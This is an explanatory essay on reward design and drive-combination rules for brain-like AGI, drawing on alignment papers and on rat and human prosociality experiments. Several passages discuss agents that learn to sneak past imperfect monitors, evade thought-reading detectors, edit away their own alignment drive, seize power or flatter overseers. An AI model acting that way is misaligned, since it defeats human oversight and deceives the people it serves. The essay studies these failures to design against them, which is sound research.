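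Some commenters thought the essay's conclusion was too strong. One said that today's rewards cover short tasks, so they would teach sneaking only if it brought reward quickly. Byrnes answered that people can plan further ahead than they have lived, and that his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan. The commenter also objected that AI assistants that monitor the agent needn't be perfect, only good enough that it can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes partly accepted this and softened his text, but still held that occasional successes would leave the agent wanting to escape, even if monitoring always prevented it. Similarly, a small child who enjoys the top of a climbing frame can want to go to space without being able to get there.

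Byrnes gives two reasons why today's chatbots don't seem to want such things. First, their ability comes mostly from learning to predict text, and later training on human ratings doesn't add to it, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its abilities from reward-driven learning and planning. Second, this later training rewards them for short tasks, which limits any motive to seek power over the long term.

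### Rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes thinks human social drives avoid this problem because they respond to a person's own thoughts. In his thought experiment about the distant aliens, the idea of harming them is unpleasant even though nobody would ever know. A reward function that did the same would need some access to the agent's learned concepts.

Many safety researchers think it is dangerous to train an AI against a detector that looks for bad thoughts. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* opens with their objection, which Byrnes thinks is generally right. If training punishes an AI whenever the detector finds a bad thought, the AI may have fewer bad thoughts, or it may have ones that the detector can't find. Yudkowsky made this point in 2022, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique".

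Byrnes's defence relies on the separation between beliefs and desires in a brain-like system. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what a person believes without changing what they want. Reward changes desires instead, so it needn't distort the beliefs that the detector reads. For example, being terrified of spiders doesn't make someone worse at recognising them. An AI that mixes its beliefs and desires in one network would lack this protection.

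Even if the detector stays accurate, the agent can still avoid having the thought. A thought-reading penalty for harming someone applies only if the agent is thinking about the victim, whereas a behaviour-only penalty applies either way. Motivated avoidance can therefore defeat the kind of reward that Byrnes thinks could prevent deception. For example, an agent might escape the penalty by staying ignorant of what its plans do to people.

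Another commenter argued that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" also applies to imperfect thought-reading rewards, because an agent that understood itself well enough could fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that curiosity also rewards thoughts and makes alignment harder, so thought-reading isn't enough by itself. But he thinks it is necessary if developers train the agent by reward at all.

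### Should reward keep reshaping desires?

Continued learning fits an agent's desires to the errors in its reward function, so designers might at some point stop rewards from changing what the agent wants. The agent would still learn facts about the world.

In 2023, Byrnes sketched an extreme version in which developers would find the concept of human flourishing inside the agent, make it extremely desirable, and then prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan, because each concept is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the agent learns.

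Suppose an agent that wants to be helpful meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking him out of his faith might make him happier, but he would hate the idea now, so it fits some associations of "helpful" and conflicts with others. A person would think about the case from several angles and consult their social instincts each time. If the agent's desires no longer respond to any such instincts, Byrnes isn't sure what it would do. It might settle on an answer almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old idea of helpfulness with more accurate concepts that it had never learned to care about.

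He thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" partly means "good". When we ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, we consult our own moral feelings, so the concept always seems to give a sensible answer. An agent without those feelings could consult only the concept's associations.

A commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it got from text and training. The commenter also argued that culture and reasoning have created much of human morality, since for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting. Byrnes had already argued that many apparently unfamiliar cases are familiar to language models because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. In his view, a truly new situation would be as strange to them as the modern world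 would be to an ancient Egyptian.

Researchers also disagree about how bad a failure would be. Some expect an agent whose desires had lost their meaning to drift gradually or make philosophical mistakes, while others expect human extinction. Byrnes leans towards expecting extinction but says he has no crisp argument for it.

Pausing only some of the learning might work better than stopping it all. In his account of human sympathy, the brain's learned person-detector updates only when a real person is in view, but it responds to thoughts about people at other times too. It therefore doesn't gradually stop responding to thoughts of absent friends, even though nothing in sight confirms that they exist.

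A paused predictor can also preserve a mistake. If just thinking of a spider frightens someone, the fear seems to confirm itself, and encountering thousands of harmless garden spiders may not remove it. Byrnes mentions carefully designed exposure therapy as a possible remedy.

In 2026 he corrected his habit of associating paused learning with kindness, as if the pause explained why he wouldn't sacrifice the aliens. He now says he wouldn't sacrifice them because his reward function responds to his belief about whether they are happy. Paused learning by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and pausing an indifferent agent's learning would keep it indifferent.

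Byrnes finds both continuing and stopping the updates intuitively unacceptable. If they continue, new technology eventually creates situations in which the reward signal no longer matches what the designers intended, while stopping them changes what the old lessons mean. He sees a related dilemma about values in general, since locking in a rule such as "torture is bad" makes an agent more predictable but might prevent moral progress or fail when the world changes.

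He tentatively favours letting the updates continue, mostly because human societies already live that way. His favoured plan, an AGI that thinks about AI risk and advises people, would also postpone the worst changes, since the AGI wouldn't need to deploy new technology. Some changes could still happen, because hard thinking about philosophy can overturn an agent's concepts even if the outside world stays the same. He would trust the agent to anticipate those and protect the values it cares about.

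### Which drive would the agent edit?

An agent that can protect its values may also be able to change its drives. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives the human examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Their reward functions favour the drug, but their learned values favour staying sober, so they change their reward functions to match those values.

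An AGI could control how its desires change much more easily than a human could, because editing code is simpler than brain surgery. It might lower the learning rate for certain desires or build a successor with different learning rules. It could also add a mechanism to inspect each change to its desires and undo the ones it disliked.

Byrnes thinks agents with long-term goals will by default want to protect their present desires. He imagines a man who has led a nuclear disarmament project for years and is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they age, though a cynic might say they are making the best of something they can't prevent.

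Whether an agent would turn down its alignment drive or leave it alone would depend on what the drive had taught it to want. If Sympathy Reward had taught it to want people to be well, it would have a reason to leave the drive alone, because turning it down would make the agent less likely to help them later. If it had mainly learned to want the unpleasant feeling caused by the drive to stop, turning the drive down would be a relief, much as naltrexone is for the addict. The same reward signals could produce either desire, and the agent would probably have some of each.

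An agent deciding whether to turn down its alignment drive might rate the loss of future help to people at −6, relief from distress at +3 and extra time for research at +2. The total is −1, so it keeps the drive as it is. If it becomes better at research and rates the extra time at +4, the total is +1 and it turns the drive down. It then cares less about people, so it accepts the next reduction more easily. An agent that rated the whole sequence of reductions before starting might refuse the first one.

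The agent could also edit its drives in the other direction. If it took pride in its compassion and curiosity kept distracting it, it might weaken curiosity, as the alcoholic weakens the pleasure of drinking. Designers would welcome this unless the agent still needed curiosity to learn. The agent might also strengthen Sympathy Reward until it outweighed respect for people's wishes, leading to the results Byrnes fears from too much sympathy. Byrnes warns that self-editing in either direction makes it hard for programmers to predict what the agent will eventually try to do.

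He thinks the motives he proposes would survive the agent's ability to edit itself, if they work at all, but says he hasn't considered this very carefully. As a further safeguard, one commenter on his essay suggested that an agent could treat its reward signal as evidence about what is valuable, much as it treats its eyesight as evidence about what is there. An agent unsure of this evidence would hesitate to do anything irreversible, presumably including removing the drive that supplied it. The commenter wasn't certain that treating reward as evidence would make a difference. An agent that decided its alignment drive was inaccurate might also be more willing to replace it.

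## Would another way of combining drives protect it better?

In a weighted sum, a big enough gain on one drive can make up for a loss on any other. So curiosity can outweigh an agent's concern for people, and an agent might decide to edit its alignment drive once extra research time became valuable enough. Other rules prevent such trades or require much larger gains to justify them, but each has its own drawbacks.

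### Strict priority

Under lexicographic priority, designers rank the drives, and the agent compares plans on the top-ranked drive, using the second only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If people's welfare ranks above curiosity, a plan that scores 7.001 for welfare and 0 for curiosity beats one that scores 7 for welfare and a million for curiosity.

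*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what sort of preference calls for this rule. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes that a small enough chance of any bad outcome can be outweighed by the chance of a good one. If you prefer $100 to $1 and $1 to death, then there is some tiny risk of death at which a gamble for the $100 is exactly as good as a certain $1. A designer who regards a death as infinitely bad rejects this, and ranks any gamble that includes one below every safe option. Two numbers then describe what the designer wants, the chance of staying safe and the expected reward, and the second matters only between options that are equal on the first.

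In their example, an agent has four steps to cross a small map on which some moves carry a 10 percent chance of disaster. From one starting point, the agent gives up a large reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it goes right for the reward.

The usual objection is that such ties hardly ever happen outside a small map. If one experiment has a 0.0001 percent chance of hurting somebody and another has a 0.00011 percent chance, the agent must choose the first, however much it could learn from the second. It would spend all its effort on ever smaller reductions in risk. Its predictions would also be slightly wrong, so random errors in the welfare score would often settle the choice. A young brain-like agent that ranked its alignment drive first might explore so little that it never learned what helps people.

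### Letting close scores count as ties

The standard method uses a threshold. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give the agent a separate prediction for each objective and a tolerance, τ. The agent discards every action whose predicted score on the top objective is more than τ below the best available. It then picks the remaining action with the highest predicted score on the next objective.

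| Action | Welfare | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | 10.0 | 1 |
| Study it without touching it | 9.8 | 6 |
| Take it apart | 7.0 | 9 |

With these invented scores, a tolerance of 0 makes the agent leave the machine alone, and a tolerance of 0.5 lets it study the machine. At 0.5 it won't take the machine apart, even for a million units of curiosity, but at 4 it will. Designers still have to choose a number, though a mistake about the size of the curiosity reward no longer matters.

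But the agent can use its tolerance again at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the top objective, compared with the best policy, is eventually at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.5, this bound is 50 when γ is 0.99 and 500 when γ is 0.999. These are worst cases, but a tolerance that looks negligible for one action can permit a lot of harm when the agent plans far ahead.

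Skalse and colleagues also prove that their agents end up with a policy that respects the ranking exactly, but under conditions that would be hard for an AGI to meet. The agent has to try every action in every situation infinitely often, and the tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which designers generally can't know in advance. The proof also doesn't cover safety during learning, when an agent that lives among people can't safely try every harmful action even once.

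Designers can instead set a fixed level above which any score is good enough. But the learning rule assumes that the value of a situation depends only on what happens next. With a fixed level, the past matters too, because an agent that has already collected 9 of the 10 units it needs should behave differently from one that has collected 2. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods for ranked objectives were heuristics without guarantees and could fail to reach the goal. They offer fixes and a new algorithm, which they say could solve these problems.

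### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the most developed proposal for a corrigible agent with ranked objectives. It uses the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off. The assistant has five objectives, ranked in the order shown. The last column gives example weights that meet Nayebi's conditions.

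| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 34 |
| Working off switch | 0, or as low as −1 if the switch becomes less reliable | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Few side effects | 0, or as low as −1 for large effects | 21 |
| Usefulness at the task | Between −B and B (here B = 1) | 1 |

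Curiosity would presumably belong with the task, at the bottom. Although Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, the assistant really maximises a weighted sum. The sum behaves like a ranking because the gaps between the weights are large enough. If w₁ to w₅ are the weights and c is the size of the smallest possible side-effect penalty, the conditions are:

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + Bw₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + Bw₅

w₄ > 2Bw₅/c

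With the example weights, acting without approval turns +34 into −34, a loss of 68. The assistant waits for approval because it could gain at most 67 in exchange (44 from truthfulness, 21 from avoiding side effects and 2 from the task).

This works because deference and truthfulness change in whole steps and the task score has a ceiling. Side effects can vary by smaller amounts. In the example c is 0.1, but if an action could have a side effect of only 0.001, w₄ would have to exceed 2,000. Nayebi's remedies include rounding side effects up to the next whole step and ignoring those below a margin, both of which bring back a threshold.

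For a single round of the game, Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps side effects to a minimum, and is as useful as it can be within those limits, even though the assistant and the human each see only part of the situation. A second theorem covers assistants that make mistakes. The chance that such an assistant acts without approval, lies or has avoidable side effects is at most a constant times the sum of its planning error and four times the error in its learned objective. For the example weights the constant is about 11, so an error of 0.001 in the learned objective could mean failure in up to 4.4 percent of rounds. Wider gaps between the weights make the constant smaller, but they also multiply any errors in the safety scores.

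The result for many rounds is much weaker than the result for one round would suggest, because it covers only agents that discount the future very steeply. The proof allows for the possibility that behaving well now makes every later round go as badly as possible, so the benefit of behaving well now has to outweigh that whole future. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for discount factors (γ) below 1/3 at best, but the conditions taken together require γ to be below 1/9. The weight on side effects has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and that sum is more than four times the side-effect weight, because three of the other weights are larger still. So 8γ/(1 − γ) has to be below 1. Even at γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for only about 1 percent of its size.

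An agent that invents solar cells would have to look much further ahead. Nayebi suggests clipping such agents' rewards, but an equal cap on every round would also shrink the benefit of behaving well now. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a farsighted assistant, though that doesn't mean the assistant would misbehave.

Nayebi distinguishes corrigibility from benefit. A perfectly corrigible assistant will harm a human who approves everything if the task is harmful to that human. The single-round guarantee that people end up no worse off therefore assumes a vigilant human who stops the assistant whenever its action looks worse than switching it off. The many-round version requires even the worst safe round to be worth the maximum task score, which almost never happens.

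The 2026 version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty for any change to the assistant's own values or weights, which partly addresses the problem of an agent editing its drives. If an attacker overwrites the values anyway, no general procedure can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave, though people can check a limited number of steps. Nayebi says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

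A more immediate difficulty for a brain-like agent would be that the assistant has to ask before every action. A newborn agent takes an enormous number of actions to learn anything, and a person who has to approve them all won't stay vigilant for long.

### A floor under the alignment signal

Designers could also tell the agent to pursue its other drives as far as it likes, provided that its alignment score stays at or above a floor, F. The usual way to enforce this is a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that adjusts itself. The agent receives:

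r = other drives + λ × alignment signal

After each round of learning, the code updates the weight λ, where η is a small step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (F − alignment score))

Suppose the floor is 10, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at 1. If the agent keeps scoring 6, λ rises by 0.4 per update and reaches 3 after five updates. Once the score is above 10, λ falls, though never below 0. The EIPO method for curiosity bonuses adjusts its weight in a similar way.

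A fixed weight on people's welfare can become far too small as the agent gets better at research, but the multiplier λ would rise until the score recovered. Developers could also monitor λ, because a rise would show that the other drives were conflicting more strongly with the alignment drive.

The floor has to be attainable, though. If it is too high, λ rises without limit until the alignment drive outweighs practically everything else, while a floor that is too low lets the agent neglect alignment a lot. To avoid guessing, Skalse and colleagues let the agent first find out how high the top score can go, then set the floor just below that. This works only if the agent has already learned to do well on the top objective.

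The multiplier also rises only after the score has fallen, which is acceptable if the agent has been a little inconsiderate but not if it has done something irreversible.

The multiplier has a less obvious fault, which shows up in the earlier choice between all-out research (10, 0), constant caretaking (0, 10) and the modest plan (4, 4). An agent that followed the rule "get the most curiosity with welfare of at least 4" would pick the modest plan if it had to choose one of the three. An agent using the multiplier never picks it. While λ is below 1 the agent only does research, so λ rises, and once λ passes 1 the agent only looks after people, so λ falls. It ends up caretaking 40 percent of the time, which makes its average welfare score exactly 4. Meeting the requirement on average would not make up for a death during one of the research periods.

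A floor under a total or an average also means that an agent that treated people very well all morning could neglect them in the afternoon and still meet its requirement. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policies under strict priority keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, whereas the best policies under constraints don't. Their version of strict priority assumes that past events don't affect what the agent should prefer now. A floor under a total breaks this assumption, because how well the agent must treat people now depends on how well it has treated them so far.

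### Drives that are satisfied

Another approach is to change the competing drives and leave the alignment drive as it is. A homeostatic drive, like hunger or thirst, has a target level and gives no further reward once the agent reaches it. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have promoted such drives for AI agents in work from 2024 to 2026, including tests.

Suppose a robot's charging drive gives a reward of 1 for each unit of charge, taking over a power station would bring 10,000 units, and the alignment drive would impose a penalty of 50 for doing it. The robot takes over the power station. If the reward instead stops increasing at 100 units, and the robot can get 100 units from a wall socket, the power station adds no reward and the penalty of 50 is more than enough to deter the robot. Saturating the drive in this way therefore removes the strongest temptations without anyone having to guess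 how large they might become.

The robot may still have reasons to do too much, such as protecting tomorrow's supply as well as today's or becoming ever more certain that its battery is full. If nothing else competes for its time, even a tiny gain in certainty can justify putting another guard on the wall socket. An agent whose curiosity drive saturates also learns less, and designers would have to choose the drive's limit before they knew how much a young agent needs to explore.

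Saturating the alignment drive would be a different mistake, because an agent that had helped five people might then have no drive to help a sixth. Jacob Cannell claims that humans already have the right arrangement, in which drives such as hunger, thirst and sex saturate quickly, apart from rare cases like a mutation that makes people permanently hungry, while altruism doesn't saturate and is part of the core of what the brain learns to pursue. His claim about altruism is doubtful, because people get tired of empathy. An AGI designed this way would have one drive with no upper limit and several that regularly saturate. If the unlimited drive were Sympathy Reward, the agent might help people once its curiosity was satisfied, but it might equally well start making hedonium, so Byrnes's worry about too much sympathy would apply in full.

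### Looking after the worst-off drive

The maximin rule, which rates a plan by its lowest score, also picks the modest research plan. It is a crude rule because it ignores everything except the lowest score. It prefers a plan that scores 4.1 on both drives to one that scores 4 on one and 100 on the other. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas have designed gentler versions, called soft maximin, which start from the idea that a loss should matter more than an equal gain. For example, an agent could transform each drive's score x before adding the results:

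f(x) = ln(1 + x) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses

The table shows how much curiosity the agent would have to gain under this rule to accept a given loss of welfare. The required gain quickly becomes very large as the loss grows.

| Loss of welfare | Gain in curiosity needed to make up for it |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 4.6 |
| 2 | about 590 |
| 3 | about 190 million |

The agent gives up a little welfare for a moderate benefit but almost never gives up a lot. Designers get something close to a hard limit without needing exact ties.

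However, the rule protects curiosity from the alignment drive as firmly as it protects the alignment drive from curiosity, which is a drawback here. If saving somebody's life meant losing 3 units of curiosity, the agent would do it only for a welfare gain of 190 million units. Designers could transform only the alignment score's losses, but they would again have to decide which drive deserves special treatment. The results also depend on the units. Doubling the scale of the welfare score turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 2, and the curiosity gain needed to offset it rises more than a hundredfold.

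This method is also vulnerable to small steps if the agent measures each loss from the current state. A loss of 0.1 needs only about 0.11 units of curiosity to make up for it, so thirty such losses need about 3.3 units in total, while a single loss of 3 needs 190 million. This is the gradual drift towards hedonium again, and to prevent it the agent would again have to judge the whole change at once.

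### Making power less attractive

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose agents that are averse to risk in the resources they control. The agent would value a quantity of resources w at:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

This value rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so the agent values a galaxy barely more than a comfortable income. A larger α makes the value approach 1 faster. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, and a rebellion would bring the agent almost unlimited resources if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the chance of success is p, a guaranteed payment of P dollars is better for the agent whenever 1 − e^(−αP) is larger than p.

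| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Payment that makes cooperation better |
|---|---|
| 10% | $11 |
| 50% | $70 |
| 90% | $231 |
| 99% | $461 |

An agent that cared about each dollar equally and had an even chance of gaining a trillion would want more than $500 billion to give up that chance. With this formula, the payment doesn't depend on how rich the agent already is, because existing wealth scales both options by the same factor. People also don't need to know what the agent wants the money for. This is the only rule here that might work when the alignment drive has failed completely, because an agent that cares nothing for people could still be safe to deal with.

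To train such an agent, MacAskill and Thornley would pay it during ordinary training and let it see the payments. Each payment would raise u in proportion to the reward the agent had just earned, so that plans with higher expected reward would also have higher expected utility. If each reward of 1 is to add 0.1 to u, the first payment is $10.54 and the ninth is $69.31. A tenth would have to be infinite, so trainers would need to cap the rewards. The agent would also learn nothing about risk from tasks with only two possible results, since any agent would maximise its chance of the better one. For such tasks, they suggest letting the agent bet on its own success.

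It isn't clear that a brain-like agent would learn the intended lesson. The payments match the reward exactly, but so does everything else that reliably comes before it. As Alex Turner argues about training in general, the agent might come to care about finishing the task and not about the money.

The bargain also depends on trust. If the agent believes that people will keep their promise with probability q, cooperation is worth at most q to it, and no offer is enough unless q is higher than p, its chance of winning. People can strike a bargain with an agent that has a modest chance of winning, but an agent that is 99.9 percent sure of winning has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that they will keep their promise.

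The formula reproduces Byrnes's objection that a preference for certainty also favours flattery. The certain $500 in his toy case has a utility of 0.993. Suppose people would believe honest advice 60 percent of the time, and the agent would earn a million dollars if they did and nothing if they didn't. Honesty then has an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent flatters people for the certain $500. An agent that valued every dollar equally would be honest, since an expected $600,000 is more than $500.

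The agent rejects honesty here for the same reason it would reject a rebellion with a 60 percent chance of success. It chooses honesty only if honesty turns out well more than about 99.3 percent of the time. That rate may be possible for work people can check. It seems much harder to reach for advice about an unprecedented danger, where people may not want to hear the answer, and this is the advice Byrnes most wants from an AGI.

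### One goal and nothing else

Max Harms would avoid the problem of combining drives by making corrigibility an AI's only goal. According to Wilbin, he would leave out moral values and even the goal of being harmless. Training would reward the model for things like being willing to shut down or give up power. He thinks nearly all current training also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources, giving them goals that conflict with deference.

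In an online discussion, Harms, who posts as Raelifin, says he prefers corrigibility to obedience. He argues that instructions leave an obedient agent a great deal of freedom, so training for obedience alone could produce an agent that subtly manipulates its users while doing as they ask. A corrigible agent would use its spare thoughts to look for ways to give people more control over it. Harms expects obedience to follow from corrigibility without direct training, much as he expects a superintelligence to want nanomachines without being trained to want them.

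A mature agent whose only goal was to keep people in control might be curious, because ignorance would make it worse at that. An untrained agent would still need an innate curiosity drive, so a brain-like agent could have a single goal only after its early training, and by then it would have learned other desires.

Byrnes argues for giving a brain-like AGI several motives, because he doesn't know how to install a complicated idea as its sole aim. He thinks the targets he could install are simple, easy to check on the spot, or connected with people's feelings, and that pursuing any one of them single-mindedly would be disastrous. So he wants to include scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness to moderate the agent's other aims. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he concludes that corrigibility is a worse target than an AGI that loves finding and sharing the truth,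 and harder to hit.

Part of his reason is strategic. He wants an AGI that helps protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence, and an assistant that helps people with whatever they were already doing might never be asked to do that. His optimist replies that some people are already working on that danger and could be the ones using the assistants. The optimist also says corrigibility is safer, because a truth-seeking AGI that went wrong could probably convince people of anything. The pessimist answers that a mistake in either design would be fatal, and calls it wishful thinking to expect a roughly corrigible agent to help people correct its remaining faults.

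By a corrigible AI, Byrnes means, following Paul Christiano, an assistant that helps people with their own projects, while Harms means an agent whose whole purpose is to keep people able to correct it. Even so, they disagree about which mistake is more dangerous. An agent with several motives may balance them wrongly, and one drive may override another, but an agent with only one motive has nothing to counteract a slightly wrong idea of human control. Byrnes doubts that anyone can teach an agent an abstract idea accurately enough to rely on it alone, and his doubt seems reasonable for an agent that learns all its concepts from scratch.

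### What every rule takes for granted

All of these rules except risk aversion start from an alignment signal and assume that it measures the right thing. Nayebi acknowledges that the framework shifts the danger of reward hacking to the quality of the measurements. The truthfulness score in the proof depends on the real state of the world, but a program could only penalize the lies it detected. Byrnes similarly complains that mathematical proposals in general tend to skip over how to find the part of a learned world model that represents a person or a shutdown switch.

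A better rule for combining drives can even make a bad alignment signal more harmful. Under strict priority, teddy bears that the agent's detectors mistook for people would come before everything ranked below people. With a floor on the alignment score, an agent that fakes a high score pushes λ to zero, and the alignment drive no longer constrains the others.

| Rule | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
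|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | The alignment score, against any trade | The other drives hardly ever count | Tiny differences and random errors decide everything |
| Priority with a tolerance | The alignment score, to within a margin | Designers have to choose the margin | Small sacrifices add up over a long horizon |
| Nayebi's weight gaps | Deference, the off switch and honesty, ahead of the task | The agent has to wait for approval | The proof covers only very short-sighted agents, and a careless overseer can approve harm |
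| Floor with a self-adjusting weight | A minimum alignment score | The floor has to be attainable | The weight rises only after the harm, and past kindness can pay for neglect |
| Saturating the other drives | People, against a drive that always wants more | The agent may learn and achieve less | The agent over-protects its supplies, or an unlimited alignment drive takes over |
| Soft maximin | Whichever drive is doing worst | The agent refuses some worthwhile sacrifices | Many small losses get through where one large loss wouldn't |
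| Risk aversion | People, against a gamble on seizing power | People have to make reliable payments | The agent prefers advice that is sure to please, and can't be bought if it is sure to win |
| Corrigibility alone | Deference, against every rival goal | The agent has no innate curiosity to get it started | Nothing makes up for a slightly wrong idea of human control |

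## What do experiments say about setting the strength?

Nearly all of these rules require designers to choose a number, such as a weight, a margin or a floor. Nobody can measure the right number for an AGI, but experimenters have measured what rats and people will give up for others, and a few have added a prosocial signal to small artificial agents.

### Rats, chocolate and a trapped cagemate

Experiments on how rodents react to another's pain began in the 1960s, according to the review *Exploring rodent prosociality*. In the best-known modern experiment, *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut inside a small restrainer. The free rat could tip the restrainer's door open if it pushed hard enough. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, usually within minutes of the start. Only 5 of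 40 learned to in the control groups, where the restrainer was empty or held a toy rat.

The researchers then gave nine rats two restrainers, one with the cagemate inside and the other with five chocolate chips. From the sixth day, the rats opened both equally quickly. Rats given an empty restrainer and a chocolate one opened the chocolate one much sooner. The researchers concluded that freeing a cagemate was worth about as much to a rat as chocolate.

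The experiment is weaker evidence about strength than it sounds, because a rat could open both doors, and most did. Even if a rat valued freeing the cagemate at 2 and the chocolate at 10, it would do best by opening both. The rats did lose some chocolate, since the freed cagemate often ate some. Rats with an empty second restrainer ate 4.8 of the five chips on average, while rats with a cagemate to free ate 3.5, a difference of about 1.3 chips. But the rats may not have foreseen this loss when they opened the door. A designer would learn equally little about the relative strength of an agent's drives if the agent had enough time both to help people and to satisfy its curiosity.

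The rats' motive is also in dispute. To test whether rats opened the door for company, the researchers changed the arena so that the trapped rat could get out only into a separate area. Nine rats were still freeing their cagemates after about a month, and they stopped opening the restrainer when it was empty. The researchers think that curiosity would have worn off by then and that the rats acted to end their cagemate's distress or their own. But *Animal empathy reconsidered* asks whether a simple desire for social contact could explain such behaviour, and *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the restraining device. An experimenter who sees only the open door can't tell a strong prosocial drive from a strong curiosity drive.

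All six females became regular openers, compared with 17 of the 24 males. The openers had also been bolder in an earlier test, approaching the edge of an open cage sooner. Mason said in a radio report carried by KACU that the rats that never opened the door tended to freeze, as if they felt their partner's distress but couldn't calm down enough to act. If she is right, some of the least helpful rats may have had the strongest reaction, and increasing their sympathy would have made them worse at helping.

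### The price of another rat's pain

To measure a drive's strength, an experimenter has to make the animal give something up to help. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, trained rats to press either of two levers, one harder to press than the other, for a sugar pellet. They noted which lever each rat preferred, then wired that lever to give a one-second shock to a rat next door. Over the next three days, they counted how often each rat still chose it.

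As a group, the rats shifted away from the lever that gave shocks, but only 9 of 24 changed their choices by more than chance would explain. Those nine cut their use of it by 25 to 80 percent.

| Condition | Rats | Rats that clearly switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks the neighbour | 24 | 9 |
| Neither lever shocks anyone | 14 | 1 |
| Neighbour gets shocks whichever lever the rat presses | 8 | 0 |
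| Neighbour is a stranger | 12 | 2 |
| Rat has never been shocked itself | 14 | 2 |
| Shock lever gives 2 pellets, the other gives 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Shock lever gives 3 pellets, the other gives 1 | 11 | 0 |

The last two rows come closest to an exchange rate between food and another rat's pain. Three rats gave up one pellet per press to spare their neighbour a shock, and no rat gave up two. That suggests the most sensitive rats would give up between one and two pellets, and the rest less than one. But if those three rats had been assigned to the two groups at random, all three would have landed in the group that had to give up only one pellet about 4 percent of the time, so the evidence for a limit between one and two pellets is thin.

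Each rat had also received four shocks before the main experiment, to make it more sensitive to another's pain. Rats that had not been shocked beforehand showed no clear switching as a group. The strength of a sympathy drive may therefore depend on experience even if the drive is innate. If an AGI's sympathy works by simulating what somebody else feels, as in Byrnes's proposed circuit, an agent that had never felt anything like pain might react weakly to others' pain however heavily the drive was weighted.

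Experience could also make the rats less sensitive to harming others. The researchers trained a separate set of 21 rats until each chose its favourite lever more than 80 percent of the time, which took about 480 extra trials. As a group, these rats didn't switch levers when their favourite began to shock a neighbour. The researchers suggest that the more habitual an action is, the less its effect on others changes it. An agent that practised its research for years before its work began to hurt anyone might be similarly unlikely to change its behaviour.

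When the researchers turned the shocks off and put three pellets on the less popular lever, switchers and non-switchers moved to it equally readily, which suggests that the non-switchers weren't just slow to change their habits. Neither the loudness of the victim's squeaks nor the time it spent frozen predicted who would switch. The difference seemed to lie in the rat pressing the lever, since switchers took longer to collect their food after shocking a neighbour and non-switchers did not.

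Six of the 24 rats also refused to press either lever on some trials. Three refused only once or twice, but the other three refused on 10, 20 and 32 of their 60 free choices. Refusing spared the neighbour but left the rat with no food. The equivalent in an artificial agent would be an alignment drive so strong that it stops the agent from working.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also reduced the effect by injecting a drug that temporarily silences neurons into the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds both to one's own pain and to another's. The 11 treated rats kept using the shock lever more than the 12 rats injected with salt water did. The researchers saw no clear change in how the treated rats collected food or froze. This fits the idea of a separate signal with its own strength. But the drug was active from the baseline session onwards, so we can't tell from this experiment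 whether it affected learning about the shocks or caring about them.

### What people will pay

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, had volunteers put a price on pain by choosing between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful electric shocks. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. In some choices volunteers could pay to reduce the pain, and in others they could profit by increasing it.

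Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, as Crockett and colleagues were surprised to find. According to the review *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the model that fitted the choices best had one number for aversion to harming oneself and a separate number for aversion to harming somebody else. In its simplest form, such a model says that a person accepts extra shocks when:

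extra money > k × extra shocks

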